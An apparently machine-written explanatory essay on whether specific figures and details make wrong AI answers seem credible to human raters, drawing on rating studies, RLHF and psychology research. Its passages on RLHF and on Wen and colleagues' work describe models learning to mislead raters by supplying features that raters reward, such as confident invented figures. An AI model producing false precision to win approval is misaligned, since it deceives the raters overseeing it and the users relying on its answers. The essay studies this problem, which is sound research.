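# Specific detail and the credibility of wrong AI answers: how figures and precise claims sway human raters, and how to test it

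## What raters judge when they judge an AI answer

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, write fluent answers to almost any question, but some of those answers are wrong. Companies and researchers therefore ask people, called raters, to judge the answers, partly to learn how good a model is and partly to improve the next one. Some raters are lawyers or engineers reading about their own field. Many are non-experts, people without training in the subject of the question, who often cannot check an answer's claims. They can still see its length, its tone, any sources and its specific detail, which means the figures, names, dates, places, quantities and similar particulars that narrow what it claims. Whether such detail sways raters, and whether it should, matters because ratings influence which models look best and what later models are trained to write.

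### The rating tasks

In the simplest task, raters judge whether an answer is correct. For *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) hired 35 freelancers, many of them teachers, writers or editors. They showed them a long passage, a question with two possible answers, and the answer a model had chosen, with its argument for that choice. The raters had three minutes. Ten students judged computer programs in the same way, but had ten minutes each and could run their own tests. Everyone stated their confidence that the answer was correct, from 0% to 100% in steps of 25, and the researchers counted anything above 50% as acceptance. Because the researchers already knew which answers were right, they could count the raters' mistakes, which is seldom possible in ordinary rating work.

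Other raters give a score. In the report on *Command A* (2025), a language model for businesses, annotators mark each answer from 1 (flawed) to 5 (perfect). A stricter form of scoring uses a rubric, a list of criteria that each carry points. For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 51 practising lawyers score legal work against rubrics written by other legal experts.

The third task is to choose between two answers. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, a visitor types a question, reads answers from two models side by side, and votes for one, calls it a tie, or rejects the pair with a button marked "both are bad". The site hides the models' names until the visitor has voted. Command A's annotators also compare two answers, after scoring them, on a five-point scale from "much better" for one to "much better" for the other.

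Choosing between answers demands less of a rater than scoring them, because the rater doesn't need a fixed idea of how good an answer should be. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analyzed 1,260,967 Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that did not change over that period. The share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, but the stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend in 2024, when people cast most of the votes. Raters' standard for an acceptable answer had risen without changing how they ranked the models.

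Raters' choices are still noisy. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) repeated 75 comparisons with the same people, who preferred the same answer both times in 68% of cases (73.9% where they had first called one answer much better, 58.6% where they had called it slightly better). In Yang and colleagues' study, lawyers judging pairs of answers built to differ in quality agreed with the majority of their peers 66.2% of the time. They could not choose a tie, so random choices would have agreed about half the time. A test of specific detail has to be able to detect an effect despite this much noise.

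### Who rates, and for how long

Arena's voters are volunteers who judge answers to their own questions. LMArena, the company that grew out of the site, argues that such people vote out of genuine interest and that many know their subject. That may well be true, but people also ask questions because they don't know the answer, and those volunteers are no better able than anyone else to catch a wrong figure.

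Much of the paid work goes to contractors. In September 2026, Cox's *Inside ‘Project Lily’* reported from leaked documents that people read ChatGPT users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models. IBTimes Australia's *Inside Project Lily* puts their number in the hundreds. According to Punto Informatico's *Le conversazioni con ChatGPT non sono segrete*, the rater summarises the user's request in one sentence, compares four answers, and notes at least three ways they meet or miss the behaviour OpenAI wants. The rater then scores each answer from 1 (unacceptable) to 7 (hard to improve) and gives written reasons. The pay can exceed $50 an hour. Raters check whether the answer addresses the question and whether it flatters, patronises or overuses emojis, but according to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*, they do not grade factual accuracy beyond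 flagging obvious mistakes. Other teams may do that, but within this project a wrong figure that looks plausible is unlikely to be marked down.

Google's contractors have to judge whether answers are true, often quickly. The Guardian spoke to ten current and former raters in 2025, in a report that Casilli (2025) reprints in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*. Wages started at $16 an hour for generalists. One rater's time limit fell from 30 minutes a task to 15, during which she had to read, fact-check and rate answers of roughly 500 words each. Another had to check answers on astrophysics and mathematics, of which he said he had "no knowledge". Such assignments were apparently policy. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* relays a TechCrunch report that in December 2024, contractors who had been free to skip prompts outside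 their expertise were told to rate the parts they understood and note that they lacked knowledge of the field. Google replied that raters also give useful feedback on style and format. They do, but a rater who understands only those aspects of an answer might be especially susceptible to an impressive number.

Research studies use raters with more expertise, who sometimes spend much more time on each judgement. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI test of models on professional tasks, people from the relevant occupation compared unlabelled pieces of work and took over an hour per comparison on average. Two graders still agreed only 71% of the time. In *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2023), paid experts in seven fields reported spending 15 to 30 minutes on each question.

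But experts can also judge quickly. The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* took a median of 4.73 minutes to score a piece of work against its rubric and 1.92 minutes to choose between two pieces. The choices also recovered the intended order of quality far better than the scores did, though Yang and colleagues acknowledge that some of the speed may come from shortcuts such as favouring the longer text. Raters for *Optimal Transport-Based Token Weighting scheme for Enhanced Preference Optimization* (2025), a paper on training methods, had two minutes per response and five criteria, which did not include accuracy: relevance, coherence, completeness, conciseness and instruction following.

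Some raters hardly read the answers they judge. The physicians' study *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) excluded every rating that took under ten seconds. *RSI Arena* (2026), a four-day voting site at a conference and online, counted a vote only if the voter had enough time to read both answers; 1,291 of 1,685 votes passed this and other checks. One contractor who had worked for several firms admitted to choosing at random or picking the worst answer on purpose, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*. Careless raters add noise to the data without making detailed answers look better, so they tend to hide any effect of detail.

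### What happens to the ratings

Developers use ratings to compare models. They compute a win rate from raters' choices by adding half the ties to the wins and dividing by the total number of comparisons. A model with 40 wins, 20 ties and 40 losses against a rival scores 50%. One such evaluation of Command A used 800 samples and about 65 annotators. Public leaderboards compare models on a larger scale. Chatbot Arena had gathered over 3 million votes by the time *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) was published. It converts votes into ratings with methods such as Bradley–Terry, which assigns each model a strength score. The difference between two models' scores predicts how often one will beat the other. LMArena also lets companies test unreleased models on its visitors and gives them some of the resulting data.

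Developers can also use ratings to train models directly, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They collect human judgements on a set of answers and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements. They then adjust the language model so that its answers score highly with the reward model. The reward model replaces raters at this stage because asking people about every trial answer would cost too much. Wen and colleagues distinguish three things that are easily confused in this procedure: whether an answer is correct, whether a rater working under time pressure approves of it, and what score the reward model gives it. Training aims to raise the score. If raters favour some feature of an answer for bad reasons, the reward model can pick up the same preference and the language model can learn to supply the feature. Not every rating is used this way.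 Google says that its contractors' ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms or models".

### One question, five answers

Talk of "detailed" or "precise" answers tends to blur several properties that an experiment has to keep apart. Take a question with a known answer. How much does a 100-metre steel bridge lengthen from winter to summer? Steel expands by about 12 millionths of its length for each degree Celsius, so a change of 40 degrees gives

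100 m × 0.000012 × 40 = 0.048 m, or 48 mm.

Suppose a model might give any of five answers. Four begin with "If the steel warms by 40 °C, the bridge lengthens by" and end differently. The fifth gives a length without stating the temperature change.

| Length given | States the 40-degree change? | Kind of answer |
|---|---|---|
| "a few centimetres" | yes | general, right |
| "48 mm" | yes | specific, right |
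| "about half a metre" | yes | general, wrong |
| "483 mm" | yes | specific, wrong |
| "48 mm" | no | specific, incomplete |

An answer is accurate if its claims are true. "A few centimetres" is accurate, though vague. Precision is how narrowly a quantity is stated, whether or not it is true. "48 mm" and "483 mm" are equally precise because both give the length to the nearest millimetre, even though the second is ten times too large. Specific detail is broader than precision because it includes names, dates and places as well as quantities. Mentioning the Forth Bridge as an example would make an answer more specific but not more precise.

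Completeness is whether the answer contains everything the question needs, including conditions and exceptions. The fifth answer is incomplete because someone whose bridge goes through a 60-degree temperature swing needs 72 mm and can't tell this from a bare "48 mm". This flaw is hard for a rater to catch because the figure is right under the assumption that the answer leaves out.

Length is also separate from detail, since "483 mm" is shorter than "about half a metre". In practice, though, more detailed answers are usually longer, and in Yang and colleagues' legal material the answers written to be better were also longer. Expressed confidence is how sure an answer sounds. An answer can be confident and general ("It must be half a metre") or tentative and specific ("possibly 483 mm"). The table above does not fully separate out confidence, because a rater could read "about" in the third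 answer as a slight admission of doubt.

The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers that raters judge correct (Wen and colleagues call it the false positive rate). The correct acceptance rate is the share of right answers that raters judge correct. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, raters accepted 41.0% of the model's wrong answers in one comparison and 46.7% in another, before the model had any RLHF.

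If 30 in 100 raters accept the wrong answer "about half a metre" and 45 in 100 accept "483 mm", the precise figure has raised the false acceptance rate by 15 percentage points. Researchers should check the right answers before concluding that the figure fooled people. If acceptance of those also rises, from 70 in 100 for "a few centimetres" to 85 for "48 mm", specific detail may have made raters more willing to accept any answer. Signal detection measures can distinguish this from a reduced ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

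The choice of task also affects what the ratings can show. Someone who prefers "483 mm" to "about half a metre" may not believe either, so a vote between two wrong answers doesn't give an acceptance rate. The incomplete answer is hard to judge in a correct/incorrect task, which has no option for "right, as far as it goes", so the researcher has to decide beforehand which verdict counts as the mistake. On a scale, a rater can mark the incomplete answer down, and in a comparison they can choose the version that states the temperature.

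There is some reason to suspect that being specific helps a wrong or incomplete answer gain acceptance. Xu and colleagues read 50 written justifications from their experts and 50 from non-expert raters in an earlier project. The experts mentioned factuality almost twice as often (36 times against 20), while the non-experts were far more likely to say that conciseness or specificity had decided their choice. However, the two groups judged different questions, and people's stated reasons are an uncertain guide to what influenced them.

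There are three competing explanations for why a rater might favour the specific answer. The first is that specific detail misleads raters. Those who cannot check an answer take its figures and names as signs of knowledge, and accept errors they would have rejected in a vaguer answer. The second, more charitable explanation is that detail is usually a reasonable guide, because people who can give exact particulars tend to know what they are talking about, but it will sometimes lead raters to a wrong answer. The third is that raters are swayed by features that accompany detail rather than by the detail itself, namely the answer's length, the number of claims in it, its tone or its citations.

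## The case that specific detail misleads raters

A rater who knows how much steel expands with heat can work out that "483 mm" is ten times too much for a 100-metre bridge. Most raters don't know this, but they still have to give a verdict. They see a length given to the nearest millimetre, and people who quote millimetres have usually measured or calculated something, so raters take the figure as a sign of knowledge and mark the answer correct. Psychologists call this attribute substitution, in which people faced with a hard question (is this true?) answer an easier one (does this look like the work of someone who knows?), often without noticing.

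Raters are tempted to judge an answer by its detail instead of its accuracy because anyone can spot detail in seconds. Detail is also a little risky for people to fake, so someone who hasn't done the calculation will often hesitate to invent a figure in case a colleague asks where it came from. That risk doesn't restrain a language model. Developers train these models largely to predict the next word, and *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) points out that this rewards plausible text over true text. A model can produce "483 mm" as easily as "about half a metre", whether or not anything supports the figure. A rater who trusts the figure as if it came from a careful engineer will then accept an error they might have caught in a vaguer answer.

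This argument depends on people finding a claim more credible when it includes details they cannot check, even if those details are false or irrelevant. Psychologists were testing such ideas with human speakers decades before ChatGPT.

### Witnesses and advisers

In the late 1980s Brad Bell and Elizabeth Loftus, who studied eyewitness testimony, gave mock jurors summaries of a trial for robbery and murder. They varied how much trivial detail the witnesses gave. A witness might recall Milk Duds and a can of Diet Pepsi rather than just a few items from the store. Jurors tended to side more with the detailed witness, even when the detail had nothing to do with the culprit. The effect was especially strong when the opposing witness admitted she could not remember such details.

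The can of Diet Pepsi was irrelevant to who committed the murder. At most, remembering it suggested that the witness was paying attention, and that seems to have made the jurors trust the testimony that mattered. An AI answer could benefit in the same way. Suppose it includes the true and easily checked fact that the Forth Bridge opened in 1890, along with the claim that the 100-metre bridge lengthens by 483 mm. A rater who checks the date may then trust the 483 mm figure more, although the date has no bearing on how steel expands. A vaguer answer, like the forgetful witness, can seem uninformed next to one with more specific detail, even when the vaguer answer is right.

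According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me*, Jerez-Fernandez, Angulo and Oppenheimer (2014) showed volunteers answers that other people had supposedly given to geography questions. Some gave a distance to two decimal places (20.85 miles) and others to the nearest whole number (21 miles). Volunteers judged the people who gave more digits to be more confident. In another experiment, volunteers played a game modelled on *The Price Is Right*, in which contestants guess what goods cost. Audience members suggested prices, some round ($60) and some not ($63). Players then chose which of them would advise them in later rounds, and InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more investment confidence* reports that they preferred those who had been more precise.

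The game resembles choosing between two AI answers, because the players had to choose an adviser without being able to check the advice. But preferring $63 to $60 may be reasonable. In ordinary conversation, someone who says $60 often means "around $60", so the round number conveys less certainty. The players took the extra digit as a sign of confidence and favoured advisers who sounded confident. Their preference doesn't show whether they ended up with worse advice, and measuring a false acceptance rate would require advice that the researchers knew to be wrong.

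A bluffer might get caught over time. Oppenheimer told InvestmentNews that, according to some research in legal psychology, people become more sceptical of someone who has been confident and wrong. When people learn how well a speaker's confidence has matched her accuracy, they take that into account too. Raters of AI answers seldom get the chance to penalise false precision in this way. They judge the answer about the bridge and move on to a question about tax law or heart disease, probably without ever finding out whether 483 mm was right.

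### Politicians and forecasters

*Politicians Appear more Competent when Using Numerical Rhetoric* (Pedersen, 2017) largely ruled out the possibility that figures impress people only because they make a statement longer. Members of a commercial web panel, of whom 1,294 began the survey and 79% finished it, read a debate between two fictitious politicians about genetically modified food. Depending on the version, the supporter of GM food, the opponent, both or neither used numbers. Adding numbers changed a claim that GM crops "markedly" reduce pesticide use, for example, into a claim that they reduce it by 50%. All the versions were between 135 and 139 words long.

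When neither politician used numbers, readers rated the two about equally competent, with 0.56 for the supporter and 0.55 for the opponent on a scale from 0 to 1. When only the supporter used numbers, the supporter scored 0.61 and the opponent 0.51. When only the opponent used them, the opponent scored 0.60 and the supporter 0.55. Because most ratings were close together, these small differences changed who came out ahead. The share of readers who thought the supporter more competent was 45% when only the supporter used numbers and 28% when only the opponent did. That 17-point gap is between two opposite situations, so it overstates what one politician gains by adding numbers.

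When both politicians used numbers, readers rated them the same as when neither did. Pedersen suspects that people rate others by comparison, which would mean that figures help mainly against a rival who has none. The same could happen when raters choose between two AI answers. When both answers are full of figures, the comparison might show no effect of detail, even if either one would have lost badly without its figures.

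In Pedersen's study, numbers barely changed readers' opinions about GM food, which were practically identical in all four groups. Of the study's results, this one fits least well with the view that specific detail misleads raters. Votes shifted a little, as the politician who supported GM food gained votes when only that side used numbers, but the opponent got no clear benefit from doing the same. So figures made a politician look more competent without making readers agree. By analogy, they might make an AI answer look expert without leading raters to mark it correct.

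Carry-over may be greater among raters. Many people already have opinions about GM food, even though Pedersen chose it as a relatively unsettled issue, but hardly anyone has a prior view on the thermal expansion of bridges. Raters with nothing else to go on may be persuaded by an answer that merely looks expert. Pedersen's change of wording also altered more than precision. "Markedly" could mean 20%, so the politician who said 50% may have made a stronger claim as well as a more precise one.

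Experiments on forecasts show the limits of what numbers can do more clearly. Suppose a financial adviser gives a share a 20% chance of rising substantially, and it does. In early experiments on forecasts of this kind, people thought better of a forecaster who had given such a percentage than of one who had called the event "unlikely", which seems to suggest that numbers raise credibility in general. Researchers later tested this idea more fully, first with 258 people and then with 601. The adviser used words or numbers, gave the share a low or high chance of rising, and turned out to be right or wrong. Everyone rated the adviser's credibility after learning the outcome.

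The early result held up. When a low forecast proved wrong, advisers who had used numbers kept more of their credibility, by 0.96 standard deviations in the smaller experiment and 0.80 in the larger. But when a low forecast proved right, advisers who had used words were seen as more credible, by 0.80 and 0.46 standard deviations. For high forecasts, such as "likely" or "about a 70% chance", the format made no difference. Across all conditions combined, using numbers did not raise credibility.

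The likely reason is that "unlikely" sounds like advice not to buy, while "a 20% chance" leaves the listener unsure what to do. The adviser who made the clearer recommendation got more of the blame when it failed and more of the credit when it worked. If so, the percentage protected the adviser who was wrong by being vague about what to do, which is nearly the opposite of how "483 mm" is supposed to impress a rater. Before the outcome was known, which is the position most raters are in, the early experiments found no significant difference between forecasters who used words and those who used numbers. Unlike most figures, a probability expresses doubt, so results about "20%" may not carry over to lengths and dates, but they do count against the idea that people trust anything with a number in it.

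### Why added detail lowers the odds

Giving credit for detail would do little harm if detailed claims were more likely to be true than vague ones. For a speaker with a fixed amount of knowledge, they are never more likely and usually less. Adding a claim B to a claim A can't raise the chance that everything said is true, because every situation in which both hold is also one in which A holds:

P(A and B) ≤ P(A).

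The more claims an answer makes, the less likely it is that all of them are true. If an answer makes ten claims, each with a 95% chance of being true, and the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. About two in five such answers will contain at least one error.

Errors in real answers are not independent. A model that confuses two bridges may give the wrong length, the wrong engineer and the wrong opening date together. If an answer makes ten claims, each with a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true lies between 50%, if no two errors ever occur together, and 95%, if one shared mistake causes every error.

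Greater precision also makes a claim less likely to be right. Suppose an engineer knows only that the bridge warms by between 35 and 45 degrees, with every value equally likely, so that it lengthens by between 42 and 54 mm. "A few centimetres" is certainly true. "5 cm", to the nearest centimetre, is right if the bridge lengthens by 45 to 55 mm, which has a 75% chance. "48 mm", to the nearest millimetre, has only about an 8% chance of being right, but a reader who sees just that figure can't tell how uncertain it is.

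People often judge a claim more likely when detail is added, although added detail can't make it more likely. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named this error the conjunction fallacy in 1983. In their best-known example, participants read about Linda, a single, outspoken woman who had cared about discrimination and social justice as a student. In one version, about 85% thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. This is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The feminist detail makes the story fit Linda better, and people seem to have judged the fit instead of the probability.

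Critics of the Linda problem argue that readers may take "bank teller" to mean "bank teller who isn't a feminist", which would make their answers sensible. That objection is harder to apply to another of Tversky and Kahneman's examples. They asked one group how probable it was that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people in the coming year. They asked a different group about an earthquake in California causing a flood that drowned more than 1,000 people. The second group gave higher estimates, although the flood it was asked about was only one of many that would fit the first description. Since neither group saw the other's question, nobody could have read the general version as excluding California. The added place and cause made the disaster easier to imagine, and a good invented detail does the same for a wrong answer.

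Raters would be wrong to think a detailed answer less likely to contain an error merely because it is detailed, but they may be judging something else. If a question asks only for the length of the Forth Bridge, a rater could reasonably pass an answer that gives the right length and the wrong opening date. Raters may also be rewarding usefulness. "Between a millimetre and a kilometre" is almost certain to be true but is no use to anyone, so a rater may prefer "48 mm" because a builder could use it.

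The calculation also holds the speaker's knowledge fixed, but people who give more precise figures may know more to begin with. Welsh, Navarro and Begg found that people's more precise estimates tended to be more accurate. This is compatible with the conjunction rule, which compares two things the same person might say, whereas a rater often has to compare two sources whose knowledge differs. The case that specific detail misleads raters therefore also needs the premise that precision is a weaker sign of knowledge in a model's figures than in a person's. That premise is plausible given how models produce text, but it doesn't follow from probability theory.

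### What raters of AI answers reward

Wen and colleagues describe a rater who was convinced by the statistics in a wrong answer. Individual cases like this are easy to find, but a pattern across many raters is harder to establish. The most direct evidence comes from Xu and colleagues, who compared the reasons experts and non-experts gave for their choices. The non-experts had rated WebGPT, a 2021 OpenAI model that searched the web before answering. Completeness decided the choice in 12 of the 50 expert justifications and 6 of the 50 from non-experts, who put more weight on conciseness and specific detail.

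One rater praised an answer for being "much more concise" and complained that its rival was "overly detailed", so these raters did not simply want more text. An answer can be both specific and concise if it gives a few well-chosen details, such as "483 mm". The claim that specific detail misleads raters therefore doesn't depend on people liking long answers.

Xu and colleagues offer an explanation close to attribute substitution. Non-experts can judge whether an answer is short and specific, but they lack the knowledge to judge whether it is true or complete. The way the two groups checked facts supports this. An expert objected that one answer implied blood thinners break up clots, which they do not. The WebGPT raters, who had the model's source documents, mostly checked whether those documents supported a statement. One noticed that an answer called a certain chemical bond the weakest kind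 when its sources said only that it was weaker than another. This careful checking still depends on the documents being right and covering everything the answer should say.

Even experts sometimes chose an answer for its detail. One thought that neither of two answers explained the subject properly, but picked the one that described the process in detail and mentioned some of the hormones involved. This may have been a sensible choice between two poor answers, but it shows that a comparison can reward detail even when the rater doesn't think the detailed answer is good.

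The contrast between the groups is weaker than it looks, because they judged different questions and had different instructions. The experts' form asked whether each answer contained factual errors, covered every aspect of the question or included irrelevant material. It did not ask about the level of detail. People tend to write about what a form asks about, so some of the experts' interest in factuality and completeness may have come from the form. The WebGPT raters had instructions to judge how useful an answer would be to the person who asked the question, and specific detail is often useful.

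They could also skip the justification, and those who wrote one averaged 46 words, compared with the experts' 174. A short note may give only the first reason that came to mind, while a longer one may be more carefully considered but no more accurate about how the person decided. The answers came from GPT-3 and WebGPT, which are so much weaker than today's models that the mix of errors must have changed.

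*Risks and NLP Design* (2024) also compared experts with non-experts, in this case crowdworkers, on answers that GPT-3 and human writers had given in 2022. The crowdworkers marked 80 to 85% of correct answers as too concise, against 52 to 55% for the experts. So these non-experts, unlike WebGPT's, often wanted fuller answers. They also gave 94.4% of GPT-3's answers the top mark for satisfaction, while experts gave it to 53.8%. The higher satisfaction marks fit the idea that people who know less about a subject judge answers less strictly. The complaints about concision fit it less well, since someone who wants a fuller answer may want an explanation or another step in the instructions rather than more figures.

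*Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (2024), now mainly of historical interest, looked at errors that people missed in programming answers. Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues collected ChatGPT's answers to 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers help one another. Of those answers, 52% contained incorrect information and 77% were wordy. Twelve programmers then compared some of ChatGPT's answers with human ones. They preferred ChatGPT's 35% of the time and overlooked its errors 39% of the time. Those who liked its answers described them as comprehensive and well written.

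The programmers were not novices, which makes the missed errors more worrying. But there were only a few of them, and ChatGPT's answers differed from the human ones in length, tone and organisation as well as in detail. Any of these differences could have caused the programmers to miss the errors. A programmer who calls an answer comprehensive may mean that it named the right functions, that it went through every step, or only that it was long.

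Oliveira and colleagues had people evaluate answers from several unnamed models over three rounds, with tasks from different disciplines. The evaluators had separate criteria, such as correctness, relevance and consistency, but often merged them into a single impression based on how well the answer read. As the tasks became denser, they relied more on surface features, and answers that were wrong but well formed passed as credible. Plausible-looking citations helped hide the errors. This fits the view that detail misleads raters who have more to check than they can manage. If an answer makes ten claims, one of them false, and a rater has time to check three at random, the rater will miss the false one 70% of the time. The seven unchecked claims still make the answer seem better researched.

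However, Oliveira and colleagues deliberately changed the tasks between rounds and replaced rating scales with checklists on the evaluation forms. In the later rounds, the evaluators had harder material, a different form and possibly less patience. Any of these could have made them judge an answer by how it looked, even if its figures and references had stayed the same.

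## The case that specific detail is a reasonable guide

A rater who wrongly accepts "483 mm" may still be following a good rule, which is to give more credit to detailed answers. People do the same when they trust a stranger's directions more because she names the streets. The rule will sometimes let a wrong answer through, but so will any rule short of checking everything. A fair test is whether raters who follow it do better than raters who ignore detail.

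### Why exactness carries information

The standard explanation comes from the philosophy of language. In *Logic and Conversation*, Grice (1975) argued that conversation is normally cooperative and that people expect one another to follow certain norms, or maxims. Two of these are that speakers should be as informative as the exchange requires (quantity) and should not say anything they believe to be false or lack adequate evidence for (quality).

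An unsure speaker can't always give as much detail as the listener needs while saying only what he has evidence for. In Grice's example, two people are planning a holiday in France, and one asks where a friend lives. The other answers, "Somewhere in the South of France," knowing that this is too vague to plan a route by. If he is being cooperative, he must lack evidence for anything more exact, so the listener infers that he doesn't know the town.

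In Grice's example, the listener infers from a vague answer that the speaker doesn't know more, whereas the defence of detail needs an inference from a specific answer to knowledge. If the speaker had named a town, the listener could have assumed that a cooperative person names one only with evidence for it, and concluded that this speaker probably had some. By the same reasoning, someone who says that a bridge lengthens by 48 mm has probably worked it out or looked it up, since otherwise they would have said "a few centimetres".

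This reasoning depends on the speaker following Grice's maxims. Grice thought that people generally do, partly because they learn to as children and find it hard to stop. He hoped to show that following them was also rational for anyone who wants to exchange information. He recognised that a speaker who quietly breaks a maxim is liable to mislead. An exact figure without evidence behind it misleads in this way, because the listener has no sign that the usual reasoning has failed.

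### Whether precise people know more

Grice described what listeners may infer, but he had no data on how often they would be right. Psychologists have since tested whether people become vaguer as they become less sure. Yaniv and Foster's *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (1995) describes choosing how precise to be as a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness. A wider range is more likely to contain the truth, but it is less useful than a narrow range that also contains it.

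Yaniv and Foster (1997), in *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*, followed this up with 44 students and 42 general-knowledge questions. The students were told to answer as they would to a friend, and they chose how precise to be. For example, they could place the first transatlantic flight in a century, a decade or a single year. Excluding the coarsest scale, which covered every possible answer, the share of answers that contained the truth ranged from 37% to 56% and was highest on the finest scale. If the students had given their best guess on the finest scale every time, only 5% would have been right. They evidently saved their exact answers for questions they knew something about.

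The conjunction argument doesn't account for the fact that listeners hear the claims people chose to make. In this study, the exact claims were at least as reliable as the vague ones.

The ranges were not very reliable, though. A second group was asked for ranges they were 95% sure contained the truth, and only 43% of the ranges did. Yaniv and Foster suggest treating a range as a sign of how large the error is likely to be, rather than as a guarantee that it contains the truth. Across their three studies, the correlation between the width of a person's ranges and the size of their errors was between 0.71 and 0.82. Some of that correlation must come from the mix of questions, because an answer in thousands of feet will tend to have both a wider range and a bigger error than an answer in years.

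*Number Preference, Precision and Implicit Confidence* (Welsh, Navarro and Begg, 2011) avoided the problem by using only questions with four-digit answers. Forty people read 40 facts, took a short break, and then answered questions on 20 of them, rating their confidence in each answer from 0 to 10. None of the true figures ended in a zero, yet about half the answers did. The researchers treated answers with more trailing zeros as less precise.

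More precise answers tended to be closer to the truth, even after the researchers controlled for how confident people said they were. Among people who varied their precision, this partial correlation averaged 0.18, compared with 0.12 for stated confidence after controlling for precision. Both correlations are weak, but a listener could learn something from an answer's precision that they could not learn from the speaker's confidence rating.

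Seven of the 40 never rounded. Their answers were off by 23.3% on average, against 12.6% for everyone else, and they were slightly less confident. Welsh and colleagues suspect that these seven typed arbitrary final digits when they didn't know the real ones. Seven people are too few for firm conclusions, but a listener who applied Grice's reasoning to them would have trusted the less accurate group.

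Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) found that ordinary speakers, too, often gave more precise answers than their own confidence justified, particularly on subjects they knew little about, even though they were free to be vague. They could avoid this when they had the option of saying "don't know". Without that option, they preferred to risk being wrong, because an answer vague enough to be safe would have been embarrassingly uninformative.

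### When listeners discount precision

If listeners reason as Grice described, they should stop giving credit for exactness when they doubt the speaker's knowledge or honesty. Such doubts should matter less if listeners are merely impressed by numbers. Zhang and Schwarz (2012) tested this in *How and Why 1 Year Differs from 365 Days* by expressing equal quantities in finer or coarser units.

In one study, 90 students read how long a construction project would take and marked the earliest and latest likely completion dates on a calendar. They allowed a window of 140 days around "1 year", 105 days around "12 months" and 84 days around "52 weeks". They expected the project to finish closer to the estimated date when the estimate used a finer unit.

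The researchers then told 128 people that a new car would come out in either "2 years" or "104 weeks", and attributed the news to either the manufacturer's chief research officer or a rumour on a fan website. They asked how late the car might be if it was late. People who had heard the news from the research officer expected a delay of 17.6 months if told "2 years" and 9.6 months if told "104 weeks". People who had heard the rumour expected delays of 17.4 and 13.8 months, a difference that was not statistically significant. The evidence that the source changed the unit's effect on expected delay was marginal (p = 0.08), but it was stronger when people rated how likely the car was to come out on time.

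A test of doubts about honesty gave a clearer result. Sixty-five people read that a power company had promised to restore electricity within "4 days" or "96 hours". When the company had a reputation for trustworthiness, people put the chance of power returning on the fourth day at 26% after reading "4 days" and 49% after reading "96 hours". When the company had repeatedly falsified its financial reports, the choice of unit made no reliable difference.

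In a later experiment that comes closer to the case of AI answers, Zhang and Schwarz (2013), in *The power of precise numbers*, asked 112 people to estimate what retailers pay for a DVD player that sells for either $30 or $29.75. When the price came from a retailer, people guessed a cost $8.20 below the round price but only $4.70 below the precise one, so the precise price influenced their estimates more. When a computer program had supposedly averaged the price over three shops, they guessed $7.60 below the round price and $8.10 below the precise one, and the extra digits had no detectable effect.

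Raters may therefore disregard a precise figure from a chatbot, if they think of it as a machine that produces digits. But anyone would expect an average to come out in odd cents, whoever calculated it, so the cents don't indicate how sure the source is. The experiment also used a program that nobody could mistake for a conversational partner, whereas a chatbot writes as a person would, in sentences that answer the question. A rater may well read a chatbot's "483 mm" as they would read an engineer's.

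The people in these studies had also been told that the news was a rumour or that the company had falsified its accounts. Zhang and Schwarz acknowledge that this doesn't show how alert people are to such cues when nobody points them out. Raters know in general that language models make mistakes, but an invented figure looks the same as a well-founded one. None of these experiments compared a true version with a false one, so they show that precision sways people selectively, but not whether it leads them to better judgements.

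### How much an exact figure should count

How much credit a rater should give depends on two rates: how often the source is exact when it knows the answer, and how often it is exact when it doesn't. Suppose a person knows the answers to half the questions you might ask. She gives an exact figure 80% of the time when she knows and 20% of the time when she doesn't. By Bayes' rule, the probability that she knows, given that she was exact, is

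(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8.

Her exactness raises the probability that she is right from 0.5 to 0.8. A listener who trusts her more because of it is reasoning well, but one in five of her exact answers will still be wrong.

Now take a source that also knows half the answers but gives an exact figure 90% of the time when it knows and 85% of the time when it doesn't:

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.85) = 0.45 / 0.875 ≈ 0.51.

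An exact figure from the second source is almost no evidence that the source knows the answer. The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio of the two rates, which is 4 for the person and about 1.06 for the second source. Over 200 questions, a rater who accepted every exact figure would accept 100 from the person, 20 of them given without knowledge, and 175 from the second source, 85 of them given without knowledge.

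With the second source, a rough answer is more informative than an exact one because it changes the probability that the source knows by more, lowering it to 0.4. For the person, a rough answer lowers it to 0.2. A rater rarely gets this warning from a source that is nearly always exact.

A source can also deserve trust for reasons unrelated to its detail. If the second source knew 90% of the answers instead of half, about 90.5% of its exact figures would be based on knowledge. A rater would usually be right to accept one, but the detail would have raised the probability that the source knew the answer by only about half a percentage point. Similarly, raters who accept exact answers from strong models on easy questions may do well and wrongly conclude that they have learned to recognise good answers by their detail.

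### How closely models' detail tracks what they know

All these rates are invented, and the two accounts disagree partly about what the real rates are for language models. Ellinger and Groh measured something close to the real rates in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence* (2026). They asked four openly available models when and where famous people were born and died. They counted a vaguer answer, such as a year instead of a full date, as correct if it was true.

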